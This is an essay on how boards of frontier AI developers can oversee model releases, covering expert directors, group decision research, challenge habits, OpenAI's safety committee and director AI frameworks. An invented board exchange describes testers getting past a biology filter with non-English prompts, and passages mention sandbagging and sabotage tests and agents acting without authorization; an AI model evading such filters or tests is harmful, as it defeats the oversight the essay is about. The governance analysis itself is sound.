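Trust can easily become deference. Shapira and Nili call this authority bias, the tendency to give too much weight to the opinions of people who seem to know more. They cite a management professor's explanation of why the directors of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, missed a huge accounting fraud. Many of the directors were financially sophisticated, which seems to have encouraged the others to leave the accounts to these colleagues.

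Several of Shapira and Nili's interviewees said, unprompted, that once a board has a cybersecurity expert, the other members have less reason to learn about the subject. A publication from the National Association of Corporate Directors described companies that had created a seat for such an expert "with the onus landing on that person to know all and see all".

Defenders of the single expert can reply that directors will defer to somebody, and that an independent colleague is better than the company's chief scientist. Shapira and Nili answer that directors are more likely to overtrust a fellow director than an executive or a consultant, so appointing an expert could make the whole board less skeptical. This worry seems overstated for a board that already believes whatever management says, but it is more serious for a board whose members have been asking awkward questions and might stop once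 the expert joins.

A lone expert can also be wrong without anyone noticing. In 2023, Sutskever repeated a claim about GPT-4 Turbo's safety review without checking it, and his standing at OpenAI presumably made the claim more convincing.

A board's technical expert will sometimes be unable to help. Christiano may have to leave some discussions because he also works for the government. Other experts are too busy. Shapira and Nili give the example of Bethany Mayer, a former chief executive with cybersecurity expertise, who joined six boards between 2019 and 2023. They don't criticize her work, but they warn that companies may ask too much of the few people with such credentials.

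Management may also win the expert over. If only one director understands the evidence, executives have only one person to persuade, and they can do it in a private meeting before the vote. The expert might be right to change their mind, but the other directors may never learn that there was an objection, and even if they did, they couldn't judge management's answer to it.

### MIT's case for three

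The best-known evidence for having several experts comes from MIT's Center for Information Systems Research. In 2019 its researchers used software to search directors' biographies for 275 words and phrases that suggested experience with digital technology. They studied 1,233 companies with more than $1 billion in revenue, and about a quarter had at least three "digitally savvy" directors. According to MIT Sloan, those companies had 38% higher revenue growth than their peers, 34% higher return on assets and 17% higher profit margins. (These are relative differences, so 38% higher growth might mean 6.9% a year instead of 5%.)

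Companies with only one or two digitally savvy directors had no advantage. Woerner's *Digitally Savvy Boards* quotes a board chair who had watched the number grow. The chair said the first one changed little. When there were two, "they talked mostly to each other", but with three, "digital became part of every board conversation".

When the researchers repeated the analysis in 2024, 72% of boards passed, and the link with financial performance had disappeared. They then switched to a new list of words that emphasized AI and other recent technologies, and 26% of boards at 2,788 companies passed. Companies whose boards passed had an average return on equity (annual profit as a share of the shareholders' investment) 10.9 percentage points above their industry's average, while the other companies averaged 3.8 points below it.

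Woerner explains that the older digital skills had become standard, so they no longer gave a company an edge. That may be right, but researchers who change a definition after it stops working are more likely to find a pattern by chance. Some of the jump from 24% to 72% may also come from changes in how companies write directors' biographies. Shapira and Nili found that 14% of the companies they studied published a chart of their directors' skills in 2016, and 66% did in 2022.

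Companies may also attract AI-savvy directors because they are already successful. Those with AI-savvy boards were much larger than their peers, and large, profitable companies can recruit directors more easily. The 2024 comparison also groups boards that have one or two AI-savvy directors with boards that have none, so it provides little evidence about whether the third makes the difference.

MIT's number also doesn't apply well to frontier developers. OpenAI and Anthropic would probably both pass a test based on words in directors' biographies, since several of their directors have founded or run technology companies. But in early October, none of Anthropic's outside directors had worked in machine learning. Three directors with experience selling software may not know what to ask about a sandbagging test.

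### Banks with too many bankers

A board can also have too many experts. *When experts become liabilities* (Almandoz and Tilcsik, 2016; summarized by the same researchers in *Experts on corporate boards*, LSE Business Review, 2016) followed 1,307 local American banks from 1996 to 2012. It found no clear overall link between a bank's survival and the share of its directors whose main career had been in banking. But among banks that faced unusual uncertainty because they were growing fast, lending in unusual markets or competing hard for local business, those with more bankers on the board were more likely to fail.

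Almandoz and Tilcsik also drew on interviews with 73 bank executives, directors, regulators and consultants. They concluded that experts can become set in their ways and overconfident, and that other directors hesitate to contradict them. IESE's *Listen to the non-experts* (2016) adds that experts may hide gaps in their knowledge because everyone expects so much of them. Before agreeing to a loan, directors from other professions may make the bankers explain their reasoning more fully.

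Frontier developers are also growing fast and competing hard, so the warning may apply to them. But two machine-learning researchers on a board of nine are far from a majority, and most banks in the study had at least two bankers on a board of about ten. Almandoz and Tilcsik recommend balancing experts with people from other fields rather than avoiding experts.

The bankers also came from the industry they were overseeing. IESE quotes one who boasted that "every deal is doable". The closest equivalent on an AI board would be a career model builder who expects every problem to have an engineering fix. A researcher who has spent years finding ways that models fail would have different habits, though those might be just as hard to change.

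This study is more relevant to safety than MIT's because it measures failure rather than profit. Cause and effect are still uncertain, since banks that planned to take more risks may have recruited bankers to help.

### Facts that only one director knows

Deference is one danger for a lone expert, but the other directors may also ignore what the expert knows. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four students to choose the best of three candidates for student president. The best candidate had eight good points and the other two had four each. When every student had read all the facts, 83% of 18 groups chose the best candidate.

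In another 38 groups, each student read all of the best candidate's bad points but only two of the eight good ones. Each student read a different two, so the group as a whole still had all the facts. Only 18% of these groups chose the best candidate, even though the researchers had warned students that others in their group might know things they didn't. Discussion mostly reminded students of the good points of the candidate they already preferred.

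Coffeng, van Steenbergen and colleagues (2021), in *Quality of group decisions by board members*, ran a similar experiment with 141 managing and supervisory board members from Dutch nonprofits. They worked in groups of three to choose a manager, and the researchers split the facts like this:

| | Best candidate | Each of the other two |
|---|---|---|
| What each member read | 3 good points, 3 bad | 4 good points, 2 bad |
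| What the three members knew together | 7 good points, 3 bad | 4 good points, 6 bad |

Of the 42 groups that reached a decision, only 8 (19%) chose the best candidate. Members rated their satisfaction with the process at about 5.5 out of 7 on average, and the groups that chose badly were just as satisfied as those that chose well.

Groups chose the best candidate more often when more members preferred that candidate at the start. None of the 18 groups with no initial supporter did so, compared with 2 of 16 with one supporter and 5 of 7 with two. In the 1985 experiment, every group that chose the best candidate when the facts were split had also started with at least two supporters. This is some of the best evidence for a second technical director. But two people are a majority in a group of three, whereas on a board of nine they would need three more votes.

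Later research suggests that the problem is common. In *Information Sharing and Team Performance*, Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch combined 72 studies of 4,795 groups. Groups spent more time on facts that everyone already knew than on facts that only one member knew, and the difference was large (1.38 standard deviations). Groups that discussed more of their members' unique facts tended to perform better, with a correlation of 0.50.

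The bias was stronger when nobody could prove which answer was right, though only four studies covered such tasks. Safety decisions often lack a provably right answer too. Groups also shared less information when their members were less alike, even though those groups had more to gain from sharing it.

*Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* (Sharika, Thaikkandi and Platt, 2024) cites an analysis of 65 studies in which groups were eight times less likely to find the best answer when the facts were split among their members. Financial incentives don't seem to fix this. Participants in the experiment in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* had a financial incentive to choose well, but their groups still picked the worse option most of the time.

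A board may both defer to its expert and ignore what the expert knows, depending on what the expert says. Directors who already want to release a model will gladly accept an expert's assurance that it is safe, but they may pass over an awkward fact about the tests. If so, a lone expert has more influence when agreeing with management than when objecting. Neither Stasser and Titus nor Coffeng and colleagues tested this, because their groups had no recognized expert. A well-known researcher might get a better hearing than a student did.

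Better meeting procedures may not be enough. When Coffeng and colleagues gave groups a procedure for weighing the candidates, 3 of 21 succeeded, compared with 5 of 21 without one. The students in the 1985 study did far better when everyone had all the facts beforehand. A technical director should therefore write down any objections and send them to every director before the meeting. The other directors still have to understand the note, which is a good reason for the whole board to be technically literate.

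### What the studies leave open

None of these researchers measured anything like AI safety. A company whose board approved a dangerous model could have an excellent return on equity until something went wrong. Banks also fail often enough for researchers to compare their boards, but there are only a handful of frontier developers and no AI catastrophe has happened.

The experiments are artificial in other ways. They lasted about half an hour and had one correct answer. Real directors can ask for more evidence, postpone the vote or talk to the staff who ran the tests. They also have careers and friendships to protect, which could make them do worse than strangers in an experiment. The studies are useful mainly for identifying ways a board can fail, so it helps to apply them to one decision.

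### Four boards, one release

Suppose a company wants to release a model next week. Management's paper says the model is below the threshold for biological weapons, and that monitoring will catch any misuse. The paper has several problems:

- The testers gave the model only one attempt at each task.
- The company cut the testing budget by a third in June. Only the director who chairs the audit committee remembers this, and that director doesn't know it matters.
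- An outside laboratory's report, which management promised at the last meeting, is missing.
- The company's monitoring is weaker than the board's leading expert believes.
- The paper calls the remaining risk "acceptable", but the directors have never discussed how much risk they would accept.

Four boards, each with nine directors, consider this paper. On the first, one director is an expert and the others know only the vocabulary. The second has two experts who disagree about how far to trust monitoring. On the third, an expert chairs a three-person committee that has its own small staff and advises the full board. The fourth has two experts, and each of the other directors knows enough to find the weak step in a technical argument. The entries in the table are rough judgments.

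| Problem | One expert | Two experts who disagree | Expert-led committee | Literate board with experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only one attempt per task | Likely to catch it | Likely | Very likely, because staff can check the test records | Likely |
| The same flaw, with the leading expert away | Unlikely | Likely | Possible, if the staff are good | Likely |
| Budget cut that only the audit chair remembers | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely, unless the audit chair is on the committee | Fairly likely |
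| Missing outside report | Possible | Possible | Very likely, because staff track promises | Likely |
| Expert's overconfidence in monitoring | Very unlikely | Likely | Unlikely | Fairly likely |
| No discussion of acceptable risk | Possible, but the others may adopt the expert's view | Possible | Possible, but the full board may just approve the committee's view | Likely |

The budget cut is the clearest argument for technical literacy among directors other than the expert. An expert might notice that one attempt was too few without knowing why the testers stopped there. The audit chair knows about the cut but has no reason to mention it in a discussion of biology. If the audit chair understands that a model can fail a test because the testers didn't try hard enough, the board is much more likely to connect the cut to the inadequate testing.

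**Two experts who disagree** at least show their colleagues that the question is open. In the *Uncovering hidden profiles* experiment, groups that used a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that talked freely, but had more personal conflict. On a board, the other directors might just side with whichever expert agrees with management. They can avoid this by asking both experts what evidence would change their minds, and then asking management for it.

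The second expert should think differently from the first. Suppose an expert is present and free to speak at 90% of meetings, and when present notices a particular flaw 70% of the time. One such expert will catch the flaw 63% of the time. Two who work independently will catch it 86% of the time, but two who always notice and miss the same things will catch it only 69% of the time. So if two researchers trained together and share the same assumptions, the second helps mostly when the first is absent or not free to speak.

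**An expert-led committee** has more time. One director told MIT's researchers that before the company had a technology committee, technology strategy took up perhaps 20% of full board meetings. Afterwards it took up 40%, as well as most of the committee's own time. An expert without a committee role may have little influence, and Tufford and colleagues found that many AI experts held no such role. They judged that only 14% of boards had made effective use of an expert, although 25% had one. (Their criteria include owning shares or expecting to own them, which may suit investors but is a doubtful qualification for someone who might need to stop a profitable release.)

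The committee's main weakness is that the other six directors may defer to its three members as a group. The committee can reduce this risk by reporting its disagreements along with its recommendation, and by inviting the audit chair to its discussions of testing.

**A literate board with experts** would probably catch the most, but it is the hardest to build. Directors need regular teaching to keep up. If the company's own staff do all of it, nine directors may learn the same mistaken view of monitoring, and the board will again be equivalent to one expert. Outside researchers should do at least some of the teaching, including people who think the company's methods are bad.

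If a company can find only one suitable technical director, it should still appoint that person, because an imperfect check is better than none. Until it finds a second, the board can hire an outside specialist to read the same test results as the director and report to the whole board. In a foreword to the MSCI paper, Glenn Davis of the Council of Institutional Investors suggests something similar, either instead of an expert director or in addition to one. The specialist should write the report before seeing the director's conclusions, and should be available when the director is away or has a conflict of interest.

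## What makes directors challenge management effectively?

Several British banks that got into serious trouble in the 2008 financial crisis had directors with plenty of finance experience. These directors could have questioned management's plans but mostly didn't. In February 2009 the prime minister, Gordon Brown, asked David Walker, a veteran banker and former regulator, to review how well the country's banks governed themselves.

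Walker (2009), in *A review of corporate governance in UK banks*, reasoned that banks in the same markets, under the same regulators, had fared so differently that their leadership must explain much of the difference. He blamed the way directors behaved far more than the way banks had organized their boards. On major issues, he wanted boards to follow a fixed sequence:

1. Executives present a proposal.
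2. Directors challenge it in a disciplined way.
3. The board decides.
4. Executives get full authority to carry out the decision.

Many boards seem to have skipped the second step. Some directors found the business so complicated that they struggled to frame a question. Others feared that an objection would look disloyal. Directors without a finance background may have been too easily reassured by colleagues who had one. Any director could also mistake the others' silence for agreement.

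These findings are informed judgments. Walker relied heavily on consultation, including more than 180 written submissions. The banks that survived may have had boards that asked better questions, but they may also have had more cautious executives or better luck.

### What Walker asked of directors

Outside directors of major British banks typically spent about 25 days a year on the job. Walker wanted several on each board to commit at least 30 to 36 days, and the chair to commit about two-thirds of their time. Some investors and professional bodies objected to a fixed minimum, partly because it would discourage working executives from serving, so Walker allowed exceptions. He rejected full-time outside directors because they might get in the executives' way. Even 36 days is about one working day in seven, which seems low for a director of a frontier developer.

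According to an annex on board psychology by the Tavistock Institute and the consultancy Crelos, the best size for a board is 8 to 12 people, and in larger groups some members stop contributing while the rest try to agree without testing ideas. The median British bank board had 16 members. The exact limits deserve some skepticism, since they are based partly on the size of the human neocortex. In any case, the boards of OpenAI and Anthropic have no more than 12 members.

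The annex is more useful on committees. A board that feels uncomfortable about a risk it doesn't understand may hand the subject to specialists, then distrust them and reject their findings. The full board could easily treat a safety committee this way.

Before Walker's review, Britain's Combined Code, the governance standard for listed companies, already told outside directors to "constructively challenge and help develop proposals on strategy". That wording dated from 2003 and followed a review by Derek Higgs. Walker wanted bank directors' letters of appointment to spell out this duty, and regulators to consider it when approving directors. Cleary Gottlieb's *An analysis of the Walker Review of corporate governance in UK banks* says most of his recommendations were to go into the Combined Code. Companies had to follow the code or explain why they hadn't.

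The UK Corporate Governance Code replaced the Combined Code in 2010 and kept the phrase, and the 2018 version still says outside directors should provide constructive challenge. Official guidance in 2011 added that an effective board isn't necessarily a comfortable place. But British banks were subject to the same wording for years before the financial crisis, so a frontier developer won't achieve much by copying it into its own guidelines.

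### Why do informed directors stay silent?

Directors may keep a doubt to themselves because they think nobody else shares it. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance, in which most members of a group privately disagree with something but each assumes the others accept it.

Westphal and Bednar (2005), in *Pluralistic ignorance in corporate boards and firms' strategic persistence*, surveyed outside directors of medium-sized American companies (more than 200 companies, according to the Stanford Social Innovation Review). When a company was doing badly, its directors tended to underestimate how many of their fellow directors shared their concerns about its strategy. This made them less likely to speak up in meetings and made the board less likely to change strategy.

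Suppose six of nine directors privately doubt that a model is ready for release, but each thinks only one colleague agrees. If directors object only when they expect at least two allies, all six stay quiet. Each then takes the others' silence as further evidence that they support the release.

The problem was worse when directors differed more in gender, education and career, and when they had fewer friendships with one another. A machine-learning researcher who joins a frontier developer's board of business executives may therefore find it harder to voice a doubt, even though the board badly needs their knowledge. Westphal and Bednar measured friendships among outside directors, not friendships with the chief executive, so their finding may not contradict the common view that boards stay silent because they are too close. A chair could encourage friendships among outside directors by arranging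 regular time for them to talk without management, which Walker also recommended.

Simply Psychology's *Pluralistic Ignorance* notes that most research on the subject uses one-time surveys, so some of the gap may come from bad guesses or from people presenting themselves well. Westphal and Bednar also studied visibly struggling companies, and directors may find it even harder to voice doubts about safety while sales are growing.

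Fear of looking ignorant also keeps directors quiet. Malenko cites a 1989 survey in which 49% of directors felt inhibited about taking a minority position. One of the main reasons was that they didn't want to seem incompetent or uninformed. One director, explaining a vote for a controversial loan, said "it's hard to sit in a room and disagree with people you respect". The survey is old, but AI gives directors many more chances to feel uninformed. A director with technical expertise can help by asking some of the basic questions first, so others don't have to worry about looking foolish.

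### Does an assigned critic help?

Boards sometimes ask one member to play devil's advocate. Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, tested whether this works as well as real disagreement.

In Nemeth's first experiment, groups of four used computers to discuss how much compensation an injured person should get. All the participants favored a low award. The researchers had scripted every message participants saw from the others. In some groups everyone appeared to agree, while in others one member argued for a high award. Participants learned either that this was the person's real opinion or that the experimenter had asked for it, but the arguments were the same in both cases.

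According to Nemeth's account in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), people who faced a real dissenter came up with more thoughts of their own and considered both sides, while those who faced a devil's advocate thought of more reasons why their original view was right.

*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) reports the second experiment. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and then each participant listed as many solutions as possible. Real dissent led to more solutions and more creative ones. A devil's advocate made no significant difference, even when everyone knew this person believed the argument. Nemeth suspects people engage less with someone playing a part because they can't hope to change that person's mind.

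These were strangers reading scripts, and the researchers counted thoughts and solutions but didn't check whether anyone reached a better decision. In the experiment with hidden facts about candidates, groups with a devil's advocate did choose better than groups that talked freely. Westphal also recommends devil's advocates. Bukrinsky, writing for the National Association of Corporate Directors, suggests that directors take turns testing the board's assumptions under a "10th Man Rule".

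The disagreement over assigned critics is smaller than it looks. An assigned critic may help a board whose members are hiding their doubts, because the role gives one of them permission to speak. But finding out who really disagrees is better. Westphal also suggests that members write a strategy's pros and cons anonymously for the leader to read aloud, which reveals real opinions without asking anyone to play a role.

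The Catholic Church did something similar when it considered making Mother Teresa a saint. It had by then dropped the office of devil's advocate, which it created in 1587, so it invited the journalist Christopher Hitchens, who had called her a fraud, to argue against her. Although the Church decided that his argument was irrelevant, it had heard from a critic who believed what he was saying.

A frontier developer rarely needs to look far for a dissenter, because someone who tested the model may well think it isn't ready. Nemeth found that dissent can improve other people's thinking even when the dissenter is wrong, so directors don't need to be sure a tester is right before asking to hear the objection.

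### Four habits that other people can observe

Willingness to challenge is hard to measure, but some behavior would show up in a board's minutes. Each habit in this table has a weaker version that looks similar but changes nothing. The habits are inferred from the research and earlier failures, so they are less certain than techniques tested on real boards.

| Habit | Weaker version |
|---|---|
| Ask what would change management's mind | Accept "any serious safety problem" as an answer |
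| Ask for the dissenting staff view | Hear it only from the manager who overruled it |
| Refuse to decide on late papers | Complain about the papers, then vote |
| Record conditions and return to them | Approve "subject to appropriate monitoring", with no date or person responsible |

The following exchange is invented. A company wants to release a model on Tuesday, and its board meets the Friday before. The chief executive reports that testing went well and asks for approval.

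Outside testers have got past a company's biology filter exactly once. A director asks management what result would have made them wait, and the chief executive says any serious problem would have. The director asks for a number, and the head of safety says more than one success in 200 attempts.

The director then asks who on the staff is least comfortable with the release. The head of safety mentions a tester who wanted two more weeks, because nearly all the attempts were in English. The director asks to hear from the tester directly, and the chief executive agrees to leave the call. The tester says, "I tried nine in other languages on my own, and two worked."

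The chair points out that the tester's result isn't in the board papers, and that the monitoring report arrived at eleven the night before. "I'm not asking anyone to vote on this today. What do we lose by waiting three weeks?" The chief executive, back on the call, says that a rival may launch first and that the sales team has promised customers a date. Both are real drawbacks, but the board still postpones the vote. The minutes record that outside testers will make 300 more attempts in at least ten languages, that the head of safety is responsible for this, and that the board won't consider the release until it has the results.

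Three weeks later, the testers have covered four languages, with no successes. The chief executive suggests that this is enough. The director reads out the condition from the minutes, and the company holds the release until the testers have finished.

None of these questions requires a research background, but the directors need to understand why two successes in nine attempts matter more than one in 200. The two successes show that the filter has a gap, even though nine attempts are too few to estimate its failure rate.

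### Has OpenAI's safety committee challenged management?

The best public evidence of directors challenging management at a frontier developer is Zico Kolter's testimony in spring 2026 that OpenAI's safety committee had delayed models without pushback from management. Not For Private Gain quotes him as saying that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay". Many other delays came from the committee's requests for more data.

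Kolter's sworn testimony is much better evidence than a company's description of what its committee may do. It establishes that the committee has affected release dates more than once. It also suggests that the committee mostly slows releases by asking for evidence, which is less confrontational than ordering a halt. A director can object that the papers don't show a model is safe before being able to show that it is dangerous.

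The testimony leaves out most of what an outsider would need to judge the committee's work. Kolter's "sort of formally" makes it unclear whether the committee used its binding powers or only asked. The public doesn't know which models the committee delayed, for how long, or whether OpenAI changed anything in the meantime. GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI withheld in September, can't be one of the two, because Kolter testified before then. A two-day delay to finish a report would be much less impressive than a two-month delay to repair a safeguard. It would also help to know how many releases the committee approved without delay.

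Executives may have accepted the committee's requests without pushback because they respect its authority, because the requests were easy to meet, or because staff had already decided they needed more time. Kolter had some incentive to describe his committee as effective, and his account helped OpenAI answer the charge that it had abandoned its mission. His testimony may still be true, but outsiders have no committee records to check it against.

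OpenAI could publish more. Under its agreements with the attorneys general, it must report publicly each year on progress toward its mission. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to use the first report to disclose when and how the committee had required safeguards or delayed releases. It also asked OpenAI to publish the board resolution that sets out the committee's authority and the contract language that defines a "safety and security" decision. OpenAI could answer most of these questions with a short entry for each delay that gives the reason, the length and what changed, leaving out details that would help an attacker.

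### When challenge becomes a ritual or damages trust

Any habit in the table can become a formality. If directors always ask for a dissenting view, management may learn to bring a mild one that is easy to answer. A rotating critic may object only because it is their turn, and everyone then votes as planned. Directors can make this less likely by choosing for themselves which staff to hear from and by varying their questions.

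Setting a target for delays would make matters worse, because directors could meet it by holding up harmless models. It is more useful to review a few decisions each year and ask what the discussion changed.

Challenge can also damage trust. Executives who expect an interrogation may share less, especially if directors treat every reported problem as a failure of management. OpenAI's 2023 crisis shows the damage that can follow when directors and a chief executive stop trusting each other. Walker said somewhat less collegial boards would be "a small price to pay for better governance", according to MPA's *Walker Review proposes fundamental changes*. But he also warned against persistent, unconstructive challenge, and proposed an informal bargain in which directors question a plan hard and then fully support the executives who carry it out.

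That bargain works better for a bank's strategy than for the release of a frontier model, because new evidence of danger may arrive the day after the vote. Walker expected boards to reconsider a strategy when circumstances changed. A safety committee can make this easier by agreeing in advance which findings would reopen a decision. Management then knows that a director who raises one of those findings is following the agreement, not refighting a lost argument.

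Directors can also protect trust by responding constructively to bad news. If a head of safety volunteers an embarrassing test result and the board helps get more time for testing, the head of safety will probably report the next one sooner. If a year passes without the board's questions changing any test, safeguard or release date, the chair should find out whether management had already fixed the problems or the directors had stopped looking for them.

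## Do director AI competency frameworks fit frontier developers?

Directors' associations in the United States, Australia and Britain have each published guidance since 2024 on what directors should know about AI. A board that wants its directors to ask better questions can start with this guidance. However, the associations wrote mainly for companies that buy or use AI, which usually rely on others, often a frontier developer, to find out whether a model is dangerous.

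### Three frameworks

*Implementing AI Governance* (Sandlin, Ludwig and van Giffen, 2025), a guide for directors from the US National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD), divides the board's work into strategy, spending, risk and technology competency. It calls for every director to have "at least a foundational knowledge of AI" and warns boards against leaving the subject to one director or committee. It says the nominating committee should add AI proficiency to the board's skills chart, check the AI credentials that directors claim, and assess AI competence in regular director evaluations.

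An earlier NACD commission gave more guidance on evaluation. *Technology Leadership in the Boardroom* (Kenny and Denzel, 2024) reports that many of the commission's members valued 360-degree assessments, which collect ratings from the people who work with a director. One member's board hires an outside firm to do this every other year and changes firms to prevent bias. The commission left each board to define proficiency, but one attribute it suggested was "the ability to enable and not impede progress by the management team". That may be good advice for a retailer whose board is too nervous to allow any chatbot trials, but a director's job at a frontier developer sometimes includes impeding management.

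The Australian Institute of Company Directors (AICD) expects less. AICD's *A Director's Guide to AI Governance* (2026) sets the standard at a "minimum viable understanding", enough to ask the right questions and make informed decisions. The guide lists questions and warning signs, so a director would presumably show competence by using them well. A board that lacks the skills can train its members, recruit new ones or set up an advisory committee of experts.

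AICD's related article, *A practical guide to AI fluency for emerging directors*, quotes a better standard, that directors need to know enough to "ask a sharper question and recognise a weak answer". It also compares a director to a driver, who reads the dashboard and knows when to pull over but doesn't build the engine. The comparison works less well for a frontier developer, because a dashboard can be badly wrong, as the control system at Texas City was, and a director needs to know something about the underlying technology to doubt it.

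Britain's Institute of Directors (IoD) has a framework for directors in any industry. Its *Director Competency Framework* (2024) sorted 15 competencies into knowledge, skills and mindset. The IoD added a 16th, technological literacy, in 2025, according to its *Professional development and standards*. The IoD says directors on a course about the framework rate themselves on each competency, then work through realistic scenarios with an instructor.

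The IoD's *AI Governance in the Boardroom* (2025) lists twelve principles for companies that adopt AI. One is to test systems and stop using any that prove harmful. A company can stop using a faulty hiring tool, but a developer can't withdraw a model once someone has stolen its weights.

### How much of the five competencies do they cover?

The table compares each framework's main contents with the five competencies. A dash means the framework's main list has nothing on the subject.

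| Competency | NACD | AICD | IoD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning literacy | Foundational knowledge for every director | A "minimum viable understanding" | Technological literacy |
| Reading evaluation evidence | Judging pilot projects and sellers' claims | Asking how the company tests and reviews AI output | Testing systems in use |
| Information security | Data protection and unapproved tools | Patching, access controls and attacks on AI systems | Security by design |
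| National security | – | – | Watching geopolitical change |
| Catastrophic risk | – | – | – |

NACD's four areas, AICD's table of key risks and the IoD's twelve principles all leave out capability thresholds, the theft of model weights and catastrophic harm. This is reasonable for their readers. An insurance company that uses another company's model has no weights to protect, and its board has more use for advice on privacy and discrimination.

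AICD's guidance is most relevant to frontier developers where it discusses agents. It warns that an agent may do something nobody authorized, and that errors may go unnoticed for longer when agents work with little supervision. It recommends limiting what agents can read, change or do, and keeping logs of their actions. That advice would have been useful to OpenAI's directors before July 2026. But AICD also tells boards to ask how a supplier's product has been tested, which doesn't fit a frontier developer because it builds its own models.

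Some of the advice could do harm at frontier developers. AICD wants board reports to avoid unnecessary technical language, which is sensible when the details don't affect the decision. But someone simplifying a safety report may mistake a phrase such as "with one attempt per task" for unnecessary detail, although the conclusion depends on it.

The NACD guide's most transferable idea is its warning against "circular governance", in which the people being overseen set the terms of their own oversight. Sandlin and colleagues raise it in discussing reports to the board. It applies equally to a developer whose executives choose the tests, write the summary and then teach the directors how to read it.

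### What do surveys of boards measure?

In a 2025 Deloitte survey, 66% of respondents said their boards had "limited to no knowledge or experience" with AI, according to the law firm WilmerHale (2026). This is the most widely quoted figure on boards' AI knowledge. Axios' *AI gaps in the boardroom are becoming a reputational risk* (2026) credits it to McKinsey, apparently because McKinsey's *The AI reckoning* had quoted it.

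The figure is hard to interpret because the wording groups boards that know nothing with boards that know a little. The answers also depend on how modest the respondents are, so a better-informed director might rate the same board lower than a less-informed one would.

Other surveys count what boards do or whom they appoint.

| Survey or count | Who or what it covers | Finding | What it measures |
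|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte, 2025, in McKinsey | Directors in several countries | 66% report limited or no board knowledge | Self-rating |
| NACD, 2025, in Sandlin and colleagues | 211 respondents on public-company boards | Over 62% set aside meeting time for AI; 21% have checked where the company uses it | Activity |
| IoD, March 2025 | Nearly 700 directors and business leaders | Nearly two-thirds use AI tools in their own work | Personal use |
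| Unnamed report in Axios, 2026 | S&P 500 companies | 13% have a director with AI-related expertise | Experience |
| McKinsey, 2024 figures | Fortune 100 companies | 39% disclose some form of board oversight of AI | Company disclosure |

None of these surveys tested what directors know. The counts of experienced directors are more objective than self-ratings, but they depend heavily on how "expert" is defined. MSCI's figure of 25%, for a broader group of companies, is almost twice the share that Axios gives for the S&P 500. In an earlier survey, 41% of respondents claimed AI expertise on their boards. The law professor Alan Dignam wondered whether some of them had merely downloaded ChatGPT and looked at it (Fortune, 2023).

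Figures on training are no better as evidence of what directors know. WilmerHale cites NACD's finding that only 18% of boards have an established AI education plan, but this figure doesn't measure the quality of those plans. Deloitte's *Board use of AI* asked 69 respondents what their boards had done in the past six months to improve their AI competence. The possible answers included briefings from management, which can pass on management's mistakes.

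Zolla (2026), writing in NACD's magazine, recommends that directors build fluency by using AI themselves, first as a search engine and later as a collaborator. This is worth doing, but a director who uses a chatbot every day will mostly see it behave well. That experience hardly helps them judge a failure that happens once in 100,000 uses, and it may make them overconfident.

### What does the EU ask of boards?

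The European Union has a code of practice that does address frontier developers. The European Commission describes it as a voluntary way for companies to comply with the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. Its *Safety & Security Chapter*, available online from the Future of Life Institute, applies only to the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting assumed it would cover about 5 to 15 companies.

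A company that signs the code has to assign clear responsibility for severe risks at every level, including the board. It can satisfy this requirement in the following way:

- A board committee, or another suitable independent body, oversees how the company manages those risks.
- At least one executive monitors the risks and has no responsibility for research or product development.
- Someone such as the head of internal audit reports to the board on whether the system works.

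The board must also check whether the people responsible have enough staff, money, information and computing power. The code lists openly challenging risk decisions as a sign of a healthy culture. But its section on responsibilities sets no standard for what directors must know, so a company could comply even if its committee members can't understand an evaluation.

The code does cover subjects that the three directors' frameworks leave out. It requires companies to define risk levels in advance and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest level they have reached. It describes non-state outside attackers as a team of roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and a budget of up to €1 million. Its definition of insider threats includes senior managers and the AI models themselves.

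The code's requirements for a Model Report may be the most practical help to directors. The company must give the report to the AI Office, the EU's supervisor, redacting only what national-security law requires. The report must compare the model's risks when safeguards are in place with its risks after full elicitation, describe the safeguards' limitations, and outline the company's development plans for the next six months. A director should ask for the same document, since there is no good reason for a regulator to see more than the board.

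The report must also include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Random samples are much better than examples that management picked, but five is very few. If 1 transcript in 20 shows a problem, five random transcripts will all look fine 77% of the time. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and directors should too. Directors should also insist on seeing the full report before they approve a release, because the code sometimes lets a company send the regulator an interim version and deliver the rest up to 15 business days late.

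The AI Act has a provision on AI literacy, which the IoD described in June 2025 as requiring companies to train people who work with AI systems or use their decisions, whatever the level of risk. On that description, it might apply to a director who uses a chatbot to summarize board papers, but it wouldn't require the director to understand a sabotage test. Directors should check the current wording with a lawyer, because the EU has proposed changes to its AI rules in a package called the Digital Omnibus. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Securing the Future* warned that the package, if adopted, would change the timetable many companies were working to.

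### An exercise with planted flaws

A frontier developer could build a more suitable assessment from methods that directors already use. Sandlin and colleagues describe a company that put its directors through a simulated lawsuit over AI discrimination, led by independent experts, which revealed gaps in the company's procedures. A developer could do something similar with safety reports:

1. An outside specialist writes six short safety reports based on real ones and plants a serious flaw in three of them.
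2. Each director reads all six alone. For each, they write down whether they would approve the release, which step is weakest and what evidence they would request.
3. The board discusses one of the flawed reports and votes, while an outsider plays a chief executive who wants to launch next week.
4. The specialist reveals the flaws, and the directors compare them with their notes.

The three sound reports are needed because a director who rejected everything would otherwise get a perfect score. The flaws should cover all five competencies, as in these examples.

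| Competency | Planted flaw | A good response |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning literacy | Staff trained the model further after testing it | "Which results did you repeat on the final version?" |
| Reading evaluation evidence | Some test questions also appeared in the training data | "How did it do on questions it hadn't seen?" |
| Information security | The attack exercise excluded the cloud provider | "Could someone copy the weights from there?" |
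| National security | An agency was "not concerned", but the report omits what it examined | "Did it see the model's best attempts?" |
| Catastrophic risk | The report multiplies the failure rates of safeguards that share a weakness | "How often do they fail together?" |

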